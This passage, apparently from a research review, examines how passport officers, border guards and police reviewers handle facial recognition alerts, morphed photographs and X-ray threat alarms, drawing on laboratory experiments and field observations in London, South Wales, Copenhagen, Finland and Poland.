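The experiments were also too short for trust to build up. A participant who sees three cases or ten aircraft has no time to learn that a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential as they gain experience of systems that perform well. Testing this would require following the same officials for months and mixing some wrong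 advice in with the correct advice.

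## Experiments on comparing faces and searching X-ray images

People often make mistakes when comparing two photographs of a stranger, though they easily recognise friends and relatives even in bad photographs. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts typical error rates at 10–20% for good photographs taken in favourable conditions, and above 30% for the more varied pictures that agencies have to work with. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice about aircraft better than civilians did, probably in part because they were better at identifying aircraft. Most officials who compare faces for a living do not seem to get better at it through their work, so they may lack similar protection against a machine's wrong match.

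### Passport officers

In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 passport officers at their own desks in Sydney. Thirty-four students posed as applicants and went from desk to desk, handing over a card with a code on it. When the officer typed in the code, a photograph of either the applicant or another student who looked similar appeared for ten seconds. The applicants could not see the screen and did not know whose photograph it showed, so their behaviour could not reveal whether it matched.

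Officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The task was easier than their normal work because the photographs were only a few days old, and a passport photograph may be ten years old. The researchers also had to choose each lookalike from a small and varied group of students, whereas real impostors can look for a passport belonging to someone who resembles them.

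Officers with long service, some with more than 20 years in the job, did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers seldom find out whether they were right. For example, an officer who lets an impostor through will probably never hear about it.

The live test had no comparison group, so two years later the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs to compare. Together, the two groups accepted 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 89% of the pairs that showed different people. Officers took much longer than students to answer but were more accurate in only one of the four conditions, when matching a new photograph to the same person's official ID. On a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

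Individual officers' scores varied widely around these averages. Some officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

### Candidate lists

Passport agencies also use software to find people who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real Australian passport photographs and the software the passport office used. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million photographs for the most similar faces. Participants saw eight of them and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was not among them. Half of these sets of eight contained an earlier photograph of the applicant.

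| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Review staff, who checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, did no better than untrained people. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, because half the lists contained no match. That person would never catch a fraudster, but the comparison shows how unreliable the staff's answers were.

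The examiners missed genuine matches about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face much less often, an error that can lead police to an innocent person. Because there were only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the study cannot show what caused it. The examiners had more training than the review staff and spent more of their day comparing faces, but people who were good at the work may also have been more likely to stay in it.

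The software is more than a decade old, and newer systems are much more likely to put the right face on the list. That does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. White and colleagues point out that searching a huge database turns up closer lookalikes than a researcher could pick by hand from a small collection. If the person in the picture is not in the database, a better search may return wrong faces that look more like that person.

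The layout of the list may also affect how often people choose a wrong face. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on SARI, the facial recognition system used by Italian police. SARI always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, and never marks one as a match. The operator can view the candidates in groups of four or eight.

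In one experiment, 180 untrained people searched ten lists of 50 faces for a target, who appeared in half of the lists. Participants who saw the faces in a grid gave the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw them four at a time in a column and 57% for those who saw them singly. When the target was missing, participants wrongly picked a face from 28% of the lists in the grid layout and about 40% in the other two. They studied the target for five seconds and then searched from memory, though they could click on any candidate to compare the two pictures. Real operators can keep the target in view, so the advantage of the grid may be different for them.

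The similarity percentages had no detectable overall effect in this experiment. By contrast, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) found that confidence scores did have an effect in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They showed 149 people a picture of a perpetrator and three candidates, and assigned the scores at random. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the perpetrator.

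The two results may not conflict. In the Italian experiment, the software calculated the percentages from the faces, so participants who followed the percentages would often have reached the same answer as those who judged the faces on their own. The scores in the American experiment were random, which made any influence on participants' answers easy to see. The Italian experiment also had only 20 people in each combination of layout and instructions, too few to detect a small effect.

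Naser and colleagues also told some participants to ignore the percentages, as Italian officers are sometimes told to do. There is little sign that the instruction helped. Among people who saw the faces one at a time, wrong choices on lists without the target rose from 24% with no percentages to 44% with them and 52% with the instruction to ignore them. This pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it needs a larger test before officers' manuals are changed.

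In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. Participants most often misidentified the candidate whose details suggested guilt. An investigator who sees a criminal record next to the candidate's face could make the same mistake and believe that he based his decision on the face.

### When the machine answers first

A machine's verdict could lead people to make mistakes in two ways. It could distract them, so that they look less carefully and become worse at telling faces apart. Or it could leave that ability unchanged but alter how much similarity they require before they say "same person". Psychologists call the ability *sensitivity* and the required level of similarity the *criterion*. A person's criterion works much like a system's threshold, except that nobody sets it deliberately.

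Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers in Maryland, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from either a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time.

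| Label shown | Said "same" when the faces were the same person | Said "same" when they were different people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The label changed the volunteers' criterion for calling two faces a match. Those who read "same person" accepted more of the true matches and more of the false ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell true matches from false ones, did not clearly change, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss. The average shift was a modest 0.39 of a point on the scale, so most people did not abandon a firm opinion, and the label mattered most when they were already unsure.

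In live facial recognition, officers review a pair of faces only after the system has declared a match, so every pair in effect carries the label "same person". If officers respond as the volunteers did, this label always makes them more likely to accept the match than if they compared the faces without it.

Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than said they distrusted a computer's. This is another reason to doubt the value of the second check in a retrospective search, where the investigating officer knows that the operator approved the match.

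Other experiments have also found that the machine's answer influences people's judgements. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used labels that were right for 60% of face pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People were less accurate when the label was wrong. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the machine when a mask hid part of the face. A 2025 experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, links time pressure to greater reliance on the machine. Street operators often have to judge a partly hidden face quickly because the person is walking away.

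These labels were all far less accurate than a modern system. Carragher and Hancock therefore simulated a system that was right 97.6% of the time and told participants how accurate it was. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84 pairs, and this time 53 participants saw the system's answer for each pair before giving their own.

With the machine's help, participants' accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group with no help stayed at 75%. Anyone who had copied all the machine's answers would have scored 97.6%. The machine made only two mistakes in the 84 pairs and participants made about 14 on average, so they must have overruled it on at least 12 pairs where it was right. Most of their remaining errors therefore came from algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice), not automation bias (accepting wrong advice).

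When the machine wrongly called two different people the same, participants' accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than that of unaided participants in the first phase. Although participants were too sceptical of the machine in general, they were not sceptical enough when it was wrong. Telling reviewers to trust the machine more would lead them to reject fewer of its correct answers but accept more of its mistakes, and telling them to trust it less would do the opposite.

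In a second version of the experiment, participants saw the machine's similarity score as well as its decision, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. In another version, the researchers made the machine err only on pairs that people usually found easy, judging them with over 89% accuracy when unaided. Human review should work on these pairs if it works at all, but participants still often failed to correct the machine.

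All these participants were members of the public, recruited online and paid £2.50, with nothing at stake. A later experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that the people who did best with the machine's help tended to be those who were already good at matching faces. Participants also trusted automation more after using it, which fits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's warning that officials may defer to it more as they gain experience.

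### Combining independent judgments

In *fusion*, a person and a machine judge the faces separately, and a fixed rule combines their scores. Carragher and Hancock cite 2018 work by Phillips and colleagues, who found that this could be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone.

Averaging an examiner's score with a machine's works because people and machines make partly different mistakes. For example, poor lighting may mislead the machine about a pair of faces, while the examiner notices that the ears have different shapes. The examiner's low score then lowers the average and may prevent a false match. When both make the same mistake, averaging does not correct it.

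Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that separates sensitivity from criterion, gives a measure of how much there is to gain. It expresses sensitivity as a number, *d′*, which is zero for someone who is guessing and grows as same-person and different-person pairs become easier to tell apart. If the errors of a human (*h*) and a machine (*m*) are independent, and the rule gives each score the best possible weight, their combined sensitivity is

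$$d'_{\text{team}}=\sqrt{(d'_h)^2+(d'_m)^2}$$

In the experiment with the 97.6% accurate machine, people working alone had an average *d′* of 1.67 and the machine had 3.96. The formula gives 4.30 for the two together. An unbiased judge with a *d′* of 4.30 would answer 98.4% of cases correctly, making about a third fewer errors than the machine alone. When participants saw the machine's verdict and then made their own decision, they reached 2.34.

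The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the formula assumes that both sides share how strong their evidence is, not just their verdicts. It also assumes that their errors are fully independent, which is optimistic when both are looking at the same blurred photograph. But the participants' shortfall is far too large for these assumptions alone to explain.

Giving the reviewer's and the machine's scores equal weight would produce a combined *d′* of 3.98, barely better than the machine alone, and a below-average reviewer would make the result worse. Combining scores helps more when both judges are about equally good. Two judges with a *d′* of 2 would each get about 84% right alone and 92% together.

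Much of this benefit disappears if the examiner sees the machine's answer first. The examiner's score is then partly based on that answer, so combining the two scores counts it twice. When the machine wrongly reports a match, an examiner who might have given a low score gives a middling one instead, and the error goes uncorrected.

Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could judge the faces without knowing the machine's result, and a third party could then combine the two results. An agency could do this for passport applications and retrospective searches, where there is time. It would have to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, because a ranked list shows which ones the machine scored highest. This would not work for live alerts, because operators see those faces only after the machine has flagged them.

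Agencies could also reserve human judgment for cases where it helps. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary from an EU-funded research project, reports that people add little to the detection of manipulated passport photographs when the algorithm is highly confident, but provide useful evidence when it is uncertain. The summary recommends sending the uncertain cases to examiners. But nobody would then catch the mistakes the algorithm makes with high confidence.

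### Morphed passport photographs

A *morph* is a photograph that blends the faces of two people so that it resembles both. Many countries let applicants supply their own passport photograph. Someone with a clean record can therefore apply with a morph and receive a genuine passport, which a wanted accomplice can use at the border. Both a machine and an officer may accept the face.

In early experiments, participants who had not been told about morphs accepted 68% of half-and-half blends of two faces as a picture of the person shown beside them. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that even basic training in spotting the visual traces of blending improved people's performance. Better software has since made it possible to remove many of those traces.

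Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested 469 people from more than 40 countries who check identities at work, mostly government employees, along with 103 students. In one test, participants compared a suspect photograph with a trusted live picture and decided whether the suspect photograph was genuine or a morph. In the other, 410 of the professionals judged the suspect photograph alone, as officials do when someone applies online. Specialists had retouched the morphs to hide obvious flaws. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

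| Line of work | With a trusted picture | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Identity experts at embassies and police districts | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
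| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

Face comparison experts did best, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90% when they had a trusted picture. The border guards' result needs more caution because there were only 30 of them, and their two averages match those of a miscellaneous "other" group to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

A deeper problem with the scores is also that most of the test items contained morphs. According to the paper's breakdown of the 400 pairs, only 16 contained no morph, so someone who called every suspect photograph a morph would have been right 96% of the time. In the single-photograph test, 120 of the 180 images were morphs, so giving that answer every time would have scored 67%, more than the face comparison experts averaged.

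Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the success rates on genuine and morphed images, which would cancel out this advantage. But the individual scores they report do not fit that definition and seem to be the percentage of all answers that were right. The lowest score with a trusted picture, 19.75%, is exactly 79 right answers out of 400, and several scores in the other test are exact fractions of 180 that the average could not produce.

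If so, the results measure participants' readiness to suspect a morph as well as their skill at detecting one. A participant who judged most photographs genuine would score far below 50%, which would explain one participant's score of only 19.75%. The face comparison experts may be better at detecting morphs, or they may just be readier to suspect them. A border guard who has spent years looking at almost entirely genuine photographs has good reason to presume that the next one is genuine.

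The same doubt applies to the study's most hopeful finding, that average accuracy with a trusted picture rose from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the last hundred. That gain is larger than the gap between border guards and face comparison experts. The researchers take it as evidence that people learn to recognise morphs by seeing many of them. However, the website often showed participants their accuracy after each hundred pairs, so some may have learned that morphs were common and become more suspicious. Separating these two explanations would require a test with as many genuine photographs as morphs.

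The researchers also tested four detection algorithms. They state in their summary that the algorithms beat the human observers, but of the two that used a trusted picture, one was highly accurate and the other was no better than chance on these images. The programs are several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current software, but the gap between those two shows why an agency should test a product on its own photographs before relying on it.

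### Training, feedback and selection

Almost all the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course that taught them to divide a face into parts and compare each in turn, but it gave them no advantage over the students. White and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of courses using this approach also found no benefit. The method may give officers a good vocabulary for explaining a decision without improving the decision.

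Longer training did not clearly help in the morph study either. With a trusted picture, professionals with more than five years of training in face comparison averaged 62.5%, and those with none averaged 62.8%. The 30 people with six to twelve months of training had the highest average, 67.6%, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Probably few of these people had much training in morphs specifically, since Godage and colleagues say it is usually only a small part of other courses. The result is a reason not to assume that general training carries over to a new kind of fraud, but it does not show that good morph training would fail.

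Feedback looks more promising, since people can improve when they learn after each comparison whether they were right, though White and colleagues call the gains modest. Working in pairs can help too, but Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs did no better than their stronger member alone. Ordinary passport staff usually do not get both kinds of help, but specialist examiners do, because they discuss difficult cases with colleagues and sometimes learn how an investigation ended.

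The largest differences come from ability. *Super-recognisers* are people with an exceptional natural talent for faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them scored 76% on the Australian candidate-list test, compared with 69% for the examiners and 46% for students. On a difficult test with pairs of pictures showing both face and body, super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%. The groups were too small to show a reliable difference between super-recognisers and examiners, but both were clearly ahead of the students. Bobak, Hancock and Bate (2015), in *Super‐recognisers in Action*, likewise found that super-recognisers were better than ordinary people at matching faces to line-ups and recognising them from video.

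White and colleagues conclude that passport agencies should select staff by testing them. This is probably the cheapest improvement, because differences between people in face-matching ability are stable over repeated tests, whereas most training produces small gains or none. At the time of the candidate-list experiment, the Australian passport office had no formal selection process for its review staff or its examiners.

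A selection test needs to resemble the job, though, because being good at remembering faces only weakly predicts being good at comparing them. Among 28 of the Sydney officers, scores on the standard matching test predicted how well they spotted photographs that didn't show the applicant in front of them, but not how well they accepted photographs that did. An agency should also expect the people it selects to do slightly worse than they did on the test, since some of the highest scorers will have been lucky.

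The selection studies measured how well people compare faces, not how well they resist a machine's wrong answers. A police force that wants reviewers to catch false alerts should therefore include false alerts in the test. It could then reject candidates who accept too many false alerts or dismiss too many correct ones.

### Rare threats and X-ray images

Targets were common in most of these experiments. Half of the Sydney officers' photographs were false, and half of the Australian candidate lists contained a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They warn that staff may perform substantially worse in practice, because a laboratory study of photo-ID checks found that people were worse at detecting false matches when these made up only 10% of cases.

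This is the low-prevalence effect, which has two common explanations. One is that people raise their criterion: after hundreds of genuine passports, an officer needs stronger evidence before calling the next one false. The other is that people stop looking sooner because they have so seldom found anything by searching longer. A raised criterion can affect any comparison of two faces, while stopping early matters more when searching a crowded picture, so both can affect an airport screener looking at an X-ray image of a bag.

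A screener usually has only seconds to search an X-ray image of overlapping objects. Laptops and cables may hide the parts of a bomb, and an ordinary object seen from an unusual angle may resemble a weapon. Most screeners will never see a real bomb in a passenger's bag. They may also miss a knife they would have found easily in training, when they knew there were many to find.

Machines can help because they do not get bored. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that a machine's advice helped people find rare mismatches between faces but could also bias them. Baggage screeners get similar advice from automatic explosives detection software, which draws a frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be explosive. The screener then decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a search.

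As with face alerts, the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare the target is, and real explosives are extremely rare. Suppose a system catches 90% of explosives and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags. If one bag in ten contains a simulated bomb, as might happen in an experiment, half the alarms will be right. If one bag in a million contains a real bomb, only about one alarm in 111,000 will be right. Screeners' sensible decision to follow the alarms in an experiment may therefore be poor evidence of how they will treat the same system at an airport.

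People who meet one false alarm after another tend to take alarms less seriously, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Lowering a system's alarm threshold can therefore make a checkpoint less safe. Suppose a manufacturer raises the share of bombs the software marks from 80% to 90% by accepting many more false alarms, and screeners respond by acting on 75% of true alarms instead of 90%. Leaving aside bombs that screeners would notice unaided, the share of bombs that lead to a search falls from 72% to 67.5%.

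An airport can avoid this by making a search compulsory after every alarm, but passengers would wait longer and staff would search many harmless bags. Staff could also become careless, since nearly all the searches would find nothing. If screeners can instead clear an alarm without a search, the false alarm rate has to be low enough that they keep taking alarms seriously.

*Threat image projection* deals with rarity differently. The screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know in advance which threats are fictional. When the screener reports an inserted threat, or clears the bag without noticing it, a message on the screen reveals that the threat was fictional. The software records the result, and the screener checks the actual bag again if necessary.

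Projection makes screeners see threats more often, which should discourage both a high criterion and a hasty search. It also provides the feedback that passport officers lack. Because the location of each fictional threat is known, the airport can measure how often its staff would find a threat, which it could never learn from real bombs.

A screener who finds 160 of 200 projected threats has a hit rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With only 20 projections, the margin would be about 17.5 points, too wide to distinguish a good screener from a mediocre one. Managers also need to know how many harmless bags each person stops, since someone who stopped every bag would find every threat. If the library of images is small or old, experienced staff may learn to recognise the pictures instead of the threats.

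People who review face matches could be tested in the same way. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff see at work. Police could also insert known false matches to measure how often reviewers accept a wrong face. In a live deployment, the software would have to reveal the test as soon as the operator responded, before anyone stopped a passer-by.

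## Researchers' observations inside police forces and border agencies

Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police tried out live facial recognition ten times on real crowds. During the last six trials, the sociologist Pete Fussey attended the briefings of the officers who reviewed the system's alerts and watched them work for more than 50 hours. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, list what happened after each alert. The police checked the identity of everyone they stopped after an alert, so the list shows which stops were mistakes. Researchers in the field rarely find out whether a machine was right.

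| Trial | Alerts | Officers rejected the alert | Officers lost the person in the crowd | Stopped the wrong person | Stopped the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
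| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers acted on 26 of the 42 alerts. Only eight of the 22 people they managed to stop were the person on the watchlist. (Fussey and Murray set aside four further alerts, three of which came before the officers were ready to respond.)

Nobody checked the identity of the people whose alerts officers rejected, so the number of mistakes they caught is uncertain. Based on the table, officers caught at most 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or 53%. This assumes that all 16 rejected alerts were wrong and that all four people lost in the crowd were genuine matches. Some of the mistakes were easy to catch. Two of the rejected alerts had matched a passer-by to someone of a different gender, and another to someone of a different ethnicity.

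Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman, and from then on they rejected 16 out of 35. Fussey and Murray saw them grow more confident in their own judgment. But rejections did not rise steadily. Officers rejected six of nine alerts on the second day in Soho and only two of eight at the next trial, in Romford. The watchlists, crowds and equipment also changed between trials, so it is hard to say how much the officers had learned.

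### The presumption to intervene

Officers were told at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish someone's identity. But once an alert sounded, the way the team worked made a stop likely. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

Operators sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible. This saved time, because the person was walking away, but each time officers tried to make a stop. The team also went ahead when people in the van disagreed. On the last day in Romford, some street officers carried devices that showed the alerts directly. They never turned down a stop that control room staff wanted, and they often made stops that the staff had decided against.

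In each case, one person in favour was enough for a stop. Suppose two officers each independently reject 60% of wrong alerts. If a stop goes ahead when either officer wants it, the pair rejects only 36% of wrong alerts (0.6 × 0.6). If both must agree to the stop, they reject 84%. A second reviewer can therefore make the check weaker or stronger, depending on how the team settles disagreements. Officers in a van hear each other's opinions, so the real difference would be smaller.

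Acting on an alert when only one officer accepts it also finds more wanted people. If two officers each independently accept 80% of correct alerts, the pair will act on 96% of them when one vote is enough and on 64% when both must agree. At least twice in the trials, officers correctly stopped someone despite colleagues' doubts. In Soho, an officer left the van to make a stop while colleagues were starting to think the person was the wrong age, but the match was correct. In Romford, street officers stopped someone whose alert the van had rejected, and arrested a person who was on the list. Street officers decided on five stops that day, and two were correct.

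A presumption to intervene is defensible if missing a wanted person would be dangerous and a mistaken stop is brief and polite. But it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a trained officer checks every alert before anyone acts on it. According to the Metropolitan Police's 2026 log, officers seem to have caught no false alerts on screen. This may mean the presumption has survived, but the log is too unreliable to confirm it.

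In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes compare the London trials with those of South Wales Police, where researchers spent 35 hours observing seven deployments. Both forces used software from the same developer. In London, disagreements between operators always ended in an attempt to stop the person, but in South Wales they did not. This is good evidence that the presumption in favour of stopping people came from the London teams' habits rather than the technology.

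Physical conditions in London also favoured quick decisions. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer decided almost instantly, jumped out of the van and chased someone across Leicester Square. The two pictures turned out to show people with different eye colours, only one of whom had moles. Reviewers also have little time when street officers are posted close to the cameras, because the person soon passes them. Posting officers further away gives reviewers longer but risks losing the person.

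Boredom may also have contributed. Fussey and colleagues describe long days on which almost nothing happened, and suggest that officers welcomed a rare alert as a reason to act. Their situation differs from that of baggage screeners, who must notice rare targets unaided and can miss them because they are rare (the low-prevalence effect). An alarm alerts facial recognition operators to the rare event, and a team outside is waiting for something to do.

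### Scores and alert volumes

Trainers in South Wales told facial recognition operators to ignore similarity scores and look at the faces. Operators still read high scores aloud, and the scores seemed to influence their decisions. In London, a high score was sometimes decisive. Fussey and colleagues see this as officers giving up some of their judgment to the machine.

The London scores, however, were a useful guide to whether an alert was correct. In the last four trials, for which Fussey and Murray give the score of every alert, all six stops based on a score of 0.61 or more were correct, compared with two of the 11 based on lower scores. Officers seem to have erred mainly by acting on low scores. But an officer who simply follows the score cannot catch a wrong alert that has a high score.

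The choice of threshold probably mattered more than anything the reviewers did. London kept it at 0.55, as the supplier recommended, throughout the trials, while South Wales raised it over time from 0.55 to 0.59. If London had used 0.59 in those last four trials, officers would have avoided seven of their nine wrong stops and missed two of the eight wanted people they found. It would also have spared them 26 of the 37 alerts. (The force now uses 0.64, but scores from different versions of the software are not directly comparable.)

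Officers in South Wales rejected a far larger share of alerts than those in London. Around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,632 alerts and operators judged 78 (3%) credible. At the other South Wales deployments up to March 2018, they accepted 80 of 268 (30%), compared with 62% in London. Much of this difference comes from the system's performance. Many photographs on the Champions League watchlist were of poor quality, so most of the alerts were obviously wrong. A small street team also could not have followed up thousands of alerts.

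Frequent wrong alerts also reduce operators' trust. One operator in South Wales became frustrated by the lack of correct alerts in his van and grew less inclined to believe the next one, while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre made several arrests with the same system that day. Each team judged the system by the few alerts it saw. The Welsh records do not show how many of the accepted alerts were correct, so it is unclear whether the operators there were better reviewers or just had more wrong alerts to reject.

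### Setting the threshold at Copenhagen Airport

Police in London and South Wales could choose their own thresholds, but at Copenhagen Airport, organisations that wanted different things negotiated the threshold. The anthropologist Perle Møhl spent five months with border guards there in 2016 and 2017, watching them work and talking to them over lunch. *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport* (Møhl, 2019) describes automated gates that compare a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. The gate opens if the score reaches the threshold and no database has a record that needs checking.

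A low threshold therefore lets more people through, including more impostors, whereas on the street it leads the police to stop more people.

The private company that ran the airport wanted short queues, because people waiting at passport control were not spending money in the shops. It used counts from ceiling sensors to press the police to process travellers faster. The police wanted to follow the threshold for the gates that Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended. Møhl illustrates the dispute with a Frontex recommendation of 50 and a company request for 42. The firm that maintained the gates set a figure in between.

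Everyone involved struggled to say who had made the decision. The guards knew that a technician had changed the setting, and they could see on their screens that people were getting through with lower scores. Their work had become less secure, although no guard had decided to be less careful. The threshold was a compromise between security and the airport's commercial interests, but to an outsider it would look like a technical setting.

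Guards could overrule the gates, but mostly when a gate had wrongly stopped an honest traveller. Sandra, a civilian guard whom Møhl accompanied, watched six gates from a glass booth. When a gate mistook luggage for a second person, or failed to recognise a face she could easily match, she opened it by hand. If an impostor scored above the threshold, the gate opened automatically, and she would have had to notice the problem while watching the other five. Document specialists once had a man try a gate three times with someone else's passport, and he almost got through once.

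Reviewers in Copenhagen dealt mainly with matches the machine had failed to make, while those in London saw only the matches it had made. Neither group routinely checked for the other kind of error (false matches in Copenhagen, missed matches in London), so knowing that a person supervises a system is not enough to tell which of its mistakes they can catch.

Some guards disliked the gates. One told Møhl that his superiors or the airport could make the gates less strict with a click of a mouse, but could not make him less vigilant. He was right about the gates but may have been too confident in himself. Passport officers tested in Sydney accepted 14% of false photographs, and guards also feel the pressure of a long queue.

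### Suspicion without a machine

For *'When something doesn't fit the story'*, Fabritius (2024) interviewed Finnish border guards about how they decide whether to let a traveller pass or send them for further inspection, and observed training at the country's Border and Coast Guard Academy. The guards said that technology and automation had not challenged their discretion. They become suspicious when a traveller's story does not fit the person's appearance, documents and surroundings, and they think data systems supply only some of this information.

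Guards who believe this may treat a risk flag as one clue among many, as the law usually requires. They may also ignore a good flag because the traveller tells a convincing story. Fabritius's study shows more about how guards understand their role than about how they respond to a particular flag. The Danish case is a reason not to take such accounts at face value, because guards can feel entirely free to decide while someone else determines which travellers they examine.

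Klajn and van der Woude's *Understanding the performance of discretion at the Polish-German border* (2026) draws on more than 900 hours that Klajn spent with Polish border guards at a regional command and three outposts in the second half of 2018. Officially, the guards used risk profiles to choose whom to check, but many relied on intuition or their own idea of who was a threat. Colleagues and superiors informally rewarded assertiveness more than impartial procedure.

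The profiles were not AI tools, but the finding suggests that a better risk model may change little if officers still earn respect by trusting their instincts. Training officers to use the model would not solve this problem, because the guards already had instructions.

Vague risk categories can also leave room for stereotypes. At Copenhagen Airport, police made spot checks on flights from within the Schengen area, where there are normally no passport controls. Frontex and the Danish authorities classed some routes as high-risk because irregular migrants often used them. The classification applied to the whole flight, so it did not help officers choose which passengers to check.

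Møhl watched two officers meet a plane from Italy. Almost all the passengers were Danish tourists, and four were of African origin. The officers checked three of these four, who all had valid documents, and the fourth walked past while the officers were busy. Several officers told her that the system in effect required racial profiling. Managers monitored the number of checks, so officers had to keep making them whether or not they found anyone.

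This resembles selective adherence, with officers using a stereotype to decide which passengers the warning was about. A flag on a specific booking or document would leave less room for this, but it could hide the same prejudice in the software if the developers trained it on records of these checks.

### People who avoid the cameras

Facial recognition can make officers suspicious of people it has not flagged. At the start of the Stratford trials, the Metropolitan Police told officers that turning away from the cameras was not suspicious in itself, but also described it as a sign that the technology was disrupting crime. By the Romford trials, officers could check the identity of anyone whose avoidance of the cameras they found suspicious.

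Police arrested eight people during the first Romford trial, but only two because of an alert from the cameras at the van. Four had drawn attention by appearing to avoid the cameras. One of these four had covered their face with a hood, and a handheld device then matched that person to a watchlist entry for a serious offence. Police arrested the other three for drug offences. The remaining two were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught nearby. The trial finished early because so many officers were busy with arrests.

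The police say officers stopped no one for avoiding the cameras during the earlier Soho trials, which took place on much busier streets just before Christmas. Campaigners who were there dispute this. If the police are right, officers with the same cameras used their discretion very differently within a few weeks.

Sandra drew the same inference in Copenhagen when she saw a man, whom she took to be East African, look at the automated gates and then go to the desk staffed by a guard, so the gates never scanned him. She was suspicious and called her colleagues, who found that he was using another person's passport.

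These successes are easy to overrate because arrest records leave out people who turned away from a camera for privacy or changed queues because the other one looked shorter. Without knowing how many such people officers stopped, nobody can say whether avoidance is good evidence of guilt. Treating avoidance as suspicious also puts the public in an awkward position, because the police presented the London trials as something people could choose to avoid.

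### Predictions and the people who pass them on

Police also use software to forecast where crimes are likely, so they can send patrols there. The evidence is useful because police forces that are organised very differently use similar tools. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam through in-depth qualitative research. Their paper is the subject of Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*.

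Meijer and colleagues found an "algorithmic cage" in the Berlin police, where the system strengthened control from above, and an "algorithmic colleague" in the Amsterdam police, where it left officers room for professional judgment. They attribute the difference to the organisations more than to the technology. The same forecast can become an instruction in a force with a strong hierarchy and a suggestion in one that expects officers to think for themselves.

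The two cities did not use identical software, and other differences between them could have contributed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisational norms. It also does not show which approach sent patrols to better places. But it is evidence against the idea that officers defer to a tool at a fixed rate, which researchers could measure once in a laboratory and apply everywhere.

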